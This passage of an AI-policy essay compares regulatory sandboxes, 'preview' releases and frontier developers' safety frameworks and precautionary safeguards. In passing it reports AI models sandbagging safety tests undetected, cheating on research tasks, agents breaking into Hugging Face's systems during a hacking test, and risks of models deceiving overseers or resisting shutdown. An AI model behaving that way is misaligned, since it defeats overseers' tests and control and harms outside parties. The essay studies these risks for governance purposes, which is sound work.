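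Before a firm reaches that stage, it may be outside the Act altogether. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. The preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but nobody has to get an authority's approval for an exemption or report using one.

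The exemption is reasonable for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but it is harder to apply to a company that uses its newest model to write its own software. The Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, so such a company may already have lost the exemption without selling anything. The company is the first to judge whether the exemption still applies, and an authority that does not know about the model cannot question that judgement.

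### Utah and Texas

Under a programme Utah created in 2024, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates "regulatory mitigation agreements" with individual companies. An agreement may lower penalties or give a company time to correct a violation before the state acts. Unlike a general exemption, it can target the specific rule that causes the difficulty.

The first agreement was with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. State law was unclear about when such a chatbot would be practising therapy without a licence. The office was studying these products at the same time, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies do with users' data. The pilot programme therefore helped close a gap in the rules within about a year, far faster than the American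 guidance on self-driving cars. But the law came only months after the agreement, so it was probably based more on the office's discussions with companies and clinicians than on any trial results.

A later agreement, which Utah announced in January 2026, carries more risk. It lets the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If the system makes a serious mistake in one renewal in 100, the chance that 250 reviews will contain none is only about 8%. If it makes one in 1,000, the chance is about 78%. The review is therefore likely to catch common errors but miss rare ones, which matter more as the number of renewals grows. Utah excluded controlled drugs, which reduces the harm from the errors that the review misses.

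Texas gives companies more time and requires more regular reports. A company can test a system for up to three years without a licence or permission that state law would otherwise require. Every quarter, the company must report on the system's performance, its own steps to address risks, and user feedback. The state cannot punish a company for breaking a rule that the programme has waived. However, it cannot waive the bans in the law that created the programme, including those on developing AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully on purpose. The programme began in January 2026, so a full three-year test cannot end before 2029.

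### The proposed federal sandbox

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let a company ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder an AI product. The company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how it would reduce them. The office would pass the request to the agency responsible for each regulation, which would generally have 90 days to respond. If the agency did not, the office would presume it had no objection.

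The bill differs from the state programmes in two ways. The science office could overrule an agency that refused a waiver, so the final decision would belong to people who do not enforce the rule and may know less about why it exists. A waiver could also be renewed four times, for a total of ten years. A trial of a new AI system rarely needs that long, and by then customers would probably depend on the product. The office would report each year on which regulations Congress should change or repeal, which would help identify rules that are too strict, but the programme has no equally direct way to identify rules that are too weak.

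### "Experimental" and "preview" releases

AI developers can present a release as a pilot without asking a regulator, by labelling the model "experimental", "preview" or "research preview". These labels have no standard meaning, and developers sometimes publish less about the safety of a model released this way than they would for a finished product. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022, with no limit on who could sign up, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever.

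The best-known dispute is about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as "experimental" and called it its most intelligent yet. Within days, anyone could use it free in the Gemini app. Google did not publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive responsible for Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. She said Google wanted to improve the model using feedback from a limited release, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. She also said Google had already tested the model's safety.

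Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Experts complained that it contained very little about the tests for dangerous capabilities. Google had said it would wait for general availability, which would have delayed the card until 17 June, 84 days after the public got access.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a promise. Google and other developers had committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to assess severe risks before deploying a model, and to be open about how they did so and whether outsiders such as governments took part. The parliamentarians argued that Google had set a dangerous precedent by releasing a model without this information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by Britain's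 AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

Google's reply addresses whether it tested the model, but the critics' stronger complaint is that nobody outside the company could check. Nothing in their case shows that Google did not test it. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication, so a three-week delay is not a clear breach. But Doshi's explanation depends on the release being limited, and a free public release is not limited in any way that matters for safety. A preview for 1,000 users could justify a late model card, as a small pilot could.

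Releases in 2026 show that developers can call a model a preview without publishing less about it. Google published a model card when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview in February. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws in software, to roughly fifty organisations that could use it for defence, so "preview" described a real limit on exposure. Anthropic still published a long report on the model's capabilities and risks.

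OpenAI reported its evaluation more briefly in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small, fast coding model, as a research preview. The announcement said briefly that the company had evaluated the model and saw no plausible chance of its reaching the "high" capability threshold for cybersecurity or biology. That may be enough for a smaller version of a model already described in detail, in which case the report is short because the model is familiar rather than because it is new. Readers have to trust the company's judgement that the two models are similar, whereas the FDA does not have to take a device maker's word that its device has a predicate.

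European law does not treat a model differently because it is labelled a preview. The AI Act applies to a provider that puts a model on the market "whether for payment or free of charge", so a free preview generally counts as a release.

### How much evidence should come before regulation

Grace periods and previews are ways of waiting for better information, and people disagree about how long governments should wait. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report mentions a partial way out of this "evidence dilemma", in which a government or company decides in advance what it will do if certain evidence of danger appears. This leaves the burden of proof with those who fear harm. Another option is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, which shifts the burden to the developer.

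Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that governments will neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. They argue that the available evidence is biased because past harms are easier to measure than unprecedented ones, companies choose what to disclose, and much of the research community depends on industry money. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce information, and list 15 aims for such rules, including registration of advanced models, incident reports and access for independent auditors.

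The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be dishonest, but not that it usually is. Tobacco companies hid their own research on smoking. Where nobody has done the research, a regulator that acts early may choose the wrong rule, as Marchant thinks Europe did with genetically engineered crops.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding, rather than hype, should guide policy, and that governments need to decide what counts as credible evidence. But they don't advise governments to wait for that evidence. They recommend that policy encourage evaluations before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers who look for flaws.

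The two papers therefore recommend mostly the same first steps for governments, but Casper and colleagues worry more about a government that does nothing because the proof is incomplete, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more about one that acts on a speculative risk and misses a real one. This difference matters in practice when a restriction would be expensive and the evidence is still weak. It matters much less for a rule requiring firms to keep records, since that costs little if the risk turns out to be small.

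The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements together, without taking that difference into account, so the duties to keep logs and technical documentation don't apply until December 2027, the same as the accuracy requirement. Missing standards are a good reason to delay a rule that firms don't know how to meet, but a weaker reason to delay one that would show how the systems are performing in the meantime.

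## How frontier AI developers choose which capabilities to test

Frontier AI developers decide for themselves which dangerous capabilities to test for. They publish the list in their frontier safety frameworks, along with the capability levels at which they would add safeguards. They promise to test major new models for the listed capabilities and act on the results, but usually promise much less for unlisted ones, even when the harm could be severe.

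At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Most developers list their risks without explaining how they chose them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five. The last column of the table shows how help with biological weapons could meet them.

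| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | A novice gets expert help to make a known pathogen |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Specialists write questions about each stage of the work |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An outbreak kills thousands |
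| Net new | People could not do the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | The novice would have failed in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Nobody can recall a pathogen that is spreading |

OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, its staff write a threat model and set two capability thresholds, High and Critical. They run automated evaluations before every major release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

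OpenAI published this version of its framework in April 2025 and was still using it in September 2026. That month, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it judged for the first time that one of its models had reached a Critical threshold, the one for cybersecurity. OpenAI has promised a revision, and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that extends beyond the current framework. Its *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

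The "net new" criterion makes novelty a reason for heavier review. If criminals could already do the same damage as cheaply with tools available in 2021, OpenAI doesn't track the capability. Keeping that date fixed is sensible, because otherwise each model would make the next one's abilities look ordinary. The thresholds also treat novelty as a reason for more scrutiny. High means that a model significantly increases an existing kind of risk, while Critical, which carries stricter duties, means that it creates a new kind with no ready precedent.

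### Severe risks without a test

A severe, new and irreversible risk can still fail to qualify because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI can then make the capability a Research Category. The company promises to develop the threat model, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the results and may recommend changes. But OpenAI doesn't promise to test each new model for the capability, and it sets no threshold at which it would hold back a release.

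The framework gives a "potential response" for each of the five Research Categories:

| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment; decide later on further rules |
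| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers or sabotage the controls on it | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require safeguards that still work despite this |
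| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon undetected | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Two of these responses depend on what the model can do in another area. A model that is very good at undermining its safeguards would not trigger the response for that category if it were below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. The only response for autonomous replication is to start tracking it.

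OpenAI used to track autonomy as a single category. It still tracks self-improvement, now as a separate category, but took the rest off the tracked list because the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature to receive the scrutiny of Tracked Categories". It also took nuclear weapons off the list, partly because much of the necessary information is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. That secrecy makes the danger harder to measure but doesn't reduce it. OpenAI also pointed out that a model can't supply fissile material, which is a good reason to think the danger is smaller.

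Under this framework, capabilities that pose a new kind of harm get heavier review, but those without an established test get lighter review. Many of the most worrying capabilities fit both descriptions, and they get the lighter review because OpenAI requires a capability to meet all five criteria.

The measurability criterion is defensible because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and staff who write meaningless tests have less time for useful ones. But how well anyone can measure a capability depends partly on how hard the developer tries. Like the chemical firms Wagner describes, a developer that must add safeguards once a risk becomes measurable has a reason not to hurry to develop the measurements. Under the EU's novel food law, by contrast, the applicant bears the consequences when tests are immature.

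OpenAI does more testing in these categories than the framework requires. For example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports sandbagging tests in which the model escaped detection when researchers pushed it to underperform on purpose. OpenAI published this unflattering result at release. However, outsiders can't hold OpenAI to tests it never promised. The research also depends on staff, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

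A developer can misjudge a capability even when it is on the tracked list. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cybersecurity was a Tracked Category, but OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

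The 2025 framework had warned of a closely related danger, that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxing or monitoring and weaken OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. OpenAI had set thresholds for hacking and tested it regularly, but had listed long-range autonomy only as a Research Category. It is hard to know whether tracking autonomy would have prevented the breach, but it would at least have given OpenAI a reason to test for the combination.

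### OpenAI's treatment of manipulation

Persuasion was also a Tracked Category until April 2025. OpenAI dropped it rather than making it a Research Category, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing, recalling that the old Critical threshold described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He accepts that society may have to respond to such a model, but thinks its developer would still be responsible for it.

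Manipulation reappeared in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework defines severe harm more broadly, to include risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and other influence operations.

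The document describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls OpenAI's approach to manipulation "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area". It also calls the tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for self-improvement, but it still describes them. The document is a public summary, so the full version may include more about manipulation.

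OpenAI's other reason for not testing manipulation before release is that monitoring afterwards may work better. This argument has some merit. Suppose someone uses a model to run 10,000 fake accounts before an election. A laboratory test could show whether one message changes a reader's mind, but not whether the accounts would change the election result. If OpenAI monitors how customers use the model, it might notice the operation and shut it down.

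Monitoring would be less effective against a model that slowly talks one lonely person into something harmful, because the conversation might look like ordinary friendship. Monitoring also begins only after people are exposed. The public document has no tier for manipulation, so outsiders can't tell how much manipulation would lead OpenAI to restrict a model. Accelerated approval of a drug at least comes with a trial, and the drug could lose its approval if the trial fails.

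Google DeepMind has gone further with testing. A company representative told Axios that it had developed new evaluations of manipulation, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). These studies may predict real influence operations poorly, but they show that a developer can measure part of the risk before release. OpenAI's argument therefore supports adding monitoring more than it supports leaving out tests.

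### How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Cohere draw up their lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It describes four thresholds:

| Threshold | What an AI system could do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 or worse |
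| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage, deliberately or not, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research and development | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI |

How easily a capability can be measured also affects this list. The last threshold covers several fields, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the others. Even for AI research, the company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

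Anthropic would consider the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would mean making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

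In July, Anthropic clarified that this second test depends on the actual pace of progress. If AI tools made research much faster but a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, the pace would not change and the test would not be met. Anthropic uses this standard because it wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. But the shortage could end quickly, and the tools would already exist.

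Anthropic's handling of autonomous replication shows another way to deal with an immature threat model, which is to set a threshold early and revise it later. Its first policy, in 2023, made this ability a trigger for stronger safeguards because the company wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. In October 2024 the company decided that the level it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards and turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further tests. Like an early approval, an early threshold can be provisional, but if it is wrong, the error is too much caution.

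The list is a minimum. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must explain how the company decided which catastrophic risks to assess. It must publish an analysis of an individual model sooner in two situations:

- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has analysed publicly.
- It determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has analysed publicly. It then has 30 days to publish.

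Both duties begin with Anthropic's own judgement of the model. The 30 days start only when the company reaches a conclusion, so a slow assessment delays the report.

Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks in version 2.2. Anthropic still limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, its model with unusual hacking skills. A developer can take a risk seriously without setting a threshold for it, but the public then has no promise to compare the developer's actions with.

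Google DeepMind starts with the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, according to METR's excerpts. It then works out the minimum abilities a model would need for each, and calls these Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, included misalignment, which OpenAI had largely left in its Research Categories. The framework proposed looking for the point at which a model can reason well enough about its goals to undermine human control.

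However, the framework describes these misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Unlike most of the other levels, they do not help define how much risk Google will accept. Google has therefore listed the risk without saying what result would be unacceptable. That is still better than leaving it out, because staff have something to test for.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on 17 April, adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated post). According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these lead to an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is still below the critical level. This gives Google earlier warning of risks it has already identified, but does less to find new ones.

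Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and risks from models that act autonomously or copy themselves, on the grounds that research on them is immature. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's objection that studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack a clear threat model. Cohere's framework concentrates on familiar harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

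Cohere may be right that much of the research was weak, and a company with less capable models might reasonably focus on harms its customers already face. But weak studies don't show that a risk is small. Cohere treats weak evidence as a reason to do nothing about these risks, whereas OpenAI at least promises to improve the evidence.

The lists of all twelve developers overlap heavily. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy and METR's list from December 2025 for the others.

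| Developer | Main risks on its list |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
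| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, discrimination on a large scale |
| G42 | Biological threats, cyberattacks |
| Magic | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication, biological weapons |
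| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |

Eleven of the twelve developers include biological weapons in their frameworks, but only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation. The developers may have independently reached the same conclusions about the greatest dangers. They also read each other's frameworks, and a category is easier to adopt when another company has already written the threat model and tests.

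### SaferAI's search for unknown risks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared all twelve frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. One researcher made the first assessment, and others checked that the scores were consistent.

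The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so closing many of the gaps doesn't require new science.

The most relevant criterion is how a developer would discover a kind of risk that nobody has listed. One method is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed idea of what they will find. All twelve developers scored between 0 and 10% on this criterion. Amazon and G42 suggested that their red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones, but none committed to a process for finding them.

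The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a framework does 18% of what is needed for safety. The weights and scores also involve judgement. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but they scored 5% and 20% on AI Lab Watch because that rating covered more than their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

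A more serious limitation is that the study scored written commitments rather than practice. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit because its framework didn't mention it. A company could also get credit for a commitment it doesn't keep. xAI, for instance, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The study also gave credit for having a process without checking whether it works.

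The scores are partly out of date. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, and predate OpenAI's governance framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. Anthropic would probably score differently now that it has to explain how it selects threat models. The finding on unknown risks depends less on fine judgements than the overall scores do, since it only requires checking whether a document includes a process. But it shows only that developers had not promised to look for unknown risks, and some of them probably were looking.

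### What the law requires for unlisted risks

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and two laws now give them legal weight. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe risks that could spread widely. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

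The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using sources such as reports of serious incidents. They then decide which of these are systemic risks for their model. Their model evaluations must include open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour.

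According to METR's extract from the Code, a signatory that has identified a systemic risk must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code allows other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks outside the four named ones. A lack of good measurements therefore changes what the developer must write down, but the developer must still decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer also makes the first judgement about which risks to list, so a weak search for risks could satisfy the Code's wording.

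California's law is narrower. It requires a framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

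A developer therefore has no duty under Senate Bill 53 to search for dangers outside that definition. It must review its framework every year and describe how it decides on updates, and it can add a risk during that review but doesn't have to. The word "foreseeable" also makes the law poorly suited to finding risks that nobody has thought of.

Enforcement could even discourage developers from committing to long lists of tests. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Each capability a company promises to test for adds a commitment it could break, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to run any tests beyond the legal minimum without promising them.

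### One invented capability under three frameworks

Suppose a new model is very good at predicting what other copies of itself will do. About 40,000 pharmacies use it to order medicines. One morning, signs of an insulin shortage appear, and each copy predicts that the others will order extra, so it triples its own order. Suppliers normally sell 40,000 crates a day and have 60,000 in stock, but the pharmacies now order 120,000. The first 20,000 pharmacies get three crates each and the rest get none.

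The copies never communicate, and each one does what a sensible pharmacist might do. But people with type 1 diabetes can die within days without insulin, so thousands of lives could be at risk. In 2021, pharmacists would have noticed the signs at different times and responded differently, giving suppliers time to ration their stock. A researcher at the developer realises before release that this could happen, but the company can only test a few copies at once and does not know how to simulate a whole market.

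Under OpenAI's framework, the risk is plausible, severe, net new and difficult to undo in time, but it isn't measurable, so the capability can't become a Tracked Category. OpenAI could make it a Research Category and release the model while it develops a test. It might also monitor the orders, but it would then learn about the problem from the pharmacies' customers.

If a university built a simulated market with thousands of copies of a model and showed that this test predicted shortages well, the capability could meet all five criteria. OpenAI could then set a High threshold. A model that crossed it would need safeguards before release, such as a limit on sudden increases in orders, even though the model would be no more dangerous than it was before the test existed.

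Anthropic's policy has no threshold that clearly covers a severe, week-long disruption to insulin supplies. The threshold for misaligned AI covers accidental sabotage, but only if it makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, which this disruption probably wouldn't. The company could still discuss the risk in its next Risk Report, and readers could ask why its selection criteria left the risk out. If the model was also much more capable overall than earlier ones, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of the model at release, but that analysis wouldn't necessarily cover this problem.

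At Google DeepMind, the outcome would depend on whether staff considered this one of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. The misalignment levels in version 3.0 wouldn't cover it, because the copies aren't trying to undermine human control. Google could write a new level for it and, if it treated that level as exploratory, as it did with misalignment, could test the model and find the problem without having said in advance how it would respond.

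The law would treat the pharmacies' problem differently in Europe and California. A developer that follows the EU Code should consider it as a possible risk to public health and decide whether it is systemic, even before anyone has a test for it. In California, the deaths and the single incident might satisfy part of the definition, but ordering too much insulin is neither a crime nor an escape from control, so the developer could leave the risk out of its framework even after the university had published its test.

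## What frontier AI developers do when tests cannot settle the question

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given models stronger safeguards without establishing that the models needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was safely below the company's threshold for helping novices make weapons, so it treated the model as if it had crossed that threshold. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users. Both companies followed the default that American law has applied to drugs since 1962, in which missing evidence counts against the product.

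### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic uses the term "rule-out evaluations" for tests that can show a model is below a capability threshold, and "rule-in evaluations" for tests that can show it has crossed one. Most of its tests are rule-outs, because a rule-in usually requires a complicated trial with human participants.

Anthropic ran one such trial for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

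The result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. With such small groups, a small chance difference could have changed the result. If the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

Other evidence was mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one long virology task and 72% on another; Anthropic took a score of 80% as a sign of dangerous ability. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Every plan in the trial contained critical failures, but Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process.

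When Anthropic announced the stronger protections, it explained that its policy at the time required them unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. The company had started work on them before the test results came in. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after releasing its previous model to apply them to the next one whether or not the tests required it, partly to gain practice.

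The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored past conversations, paid outsiders to report weaknesses, and introduced more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research. The company said it might remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold. This made the restrictions provisional, whereas accelerated approval of a drug makes the permission provisional until better evidence arrives.

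The cautious default was fairly easy to follow in this case because customers still got the model, though the classifiers use some computing power and block some harmless questions. A developer would find it much harder to follow if the required safeguard were to keep a model off the market.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk, the first of its products to receive that rating, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI defines the threshold as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

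The tests gave no clear answer. The agent correctly answered four of ten biology questions that required an extensive literature search, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. On questions about virology laboratory problems, the agent did no better than earlier models. Seven outside experts each used a version without safeguards for three to five hours. They thought that it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still lack practical skills. Its mistakes could also delay a partly trained person by months.

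OpenAI was cautious mainly because several small improvements could add up. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and no single release since then had improved much. A reviewer who compared each model only with the one before might approve all of them without noticing that one had crossed the threshold. Medical device reviewers face the same problem when they compare each new device with a predicate.

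The rating required OpenAI to add safeguards before release. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, put two automated filters on all the agent's traffic, and used staff and software to find and ban users who seemed to be working on a weapon. On deliberately difficult examples, the second filter caught about 84% of the dangerous answers, so OpenAI did not rely on it alone. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.

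Outsiders could see the rating more easily than they could check whether OpenAI met the requirements that came with it. A critique of the release, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own security standard for a model rated High. It added that the standard was too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove a claim of meeting it.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

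A test shows what a model did with the instructions, tools and time the testers gave it. Users may later find better instructions or connect the model to better tools, so OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Tests can greatly understate what a model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model rewrites code to make it run faster. The company counts a 200-fold improvement as equivalent to about eight hours of human work, and a 300-fold improvement as about forty. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold improvement with the standard supporting software and a 427-fold improvement with an experimental version. Testers who tried only the standard version would have placed the model just below the eight-hour mark, although it could pass the forty-hour mark.

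Testers also make mistakes. During the same round of tests, Anthropic discovered a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It reran the tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that its earlier decisions still held.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. ChatGPT agent could look up answers online that it was supposed to work out, and Mythos Preview cheated on two research tasks in ways Anthropic had not seen before, so Anthropic excluded those attempts from the results. A score is therefore a lower bound only if somebody has checked that the model got it without cheating or looking up the answers. Ruling out a capability also requires a wide margin, which Claude Opus 4's result of 2.53 did not provide.

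### What replaces an outgrown test

A model that fails an easy task almost certainly cannot do a much harder one, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. An easy test used to rule out a harder capability therefore stops being useful once models pass it.

This happened to Anthropic's tests of AI research. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so well on them that they no longer gave any evidence that it was below the threshold for automated research. Anthropic still had to decide whether the model could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. It relied on several other kinds of evidence, each of which can miss something:

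| Evidence | What Anthropic found | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 18 staff | One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer; four gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on supporting software | The views of people outside the company |
| Survey of productivity | Staff thought it made them about four times as productive, on average, as having no AI | Errors in people's estimates of their own work |
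| Trend in test scores | Anthropic's models were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before | The new model's effect on later ones |
| Checks on claimed discoveries | The model's contributions were smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind | Contributions that nobody noticed |
| Judgement of the officer in charge | The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones | Narrow abilities that could speed up research a lot |

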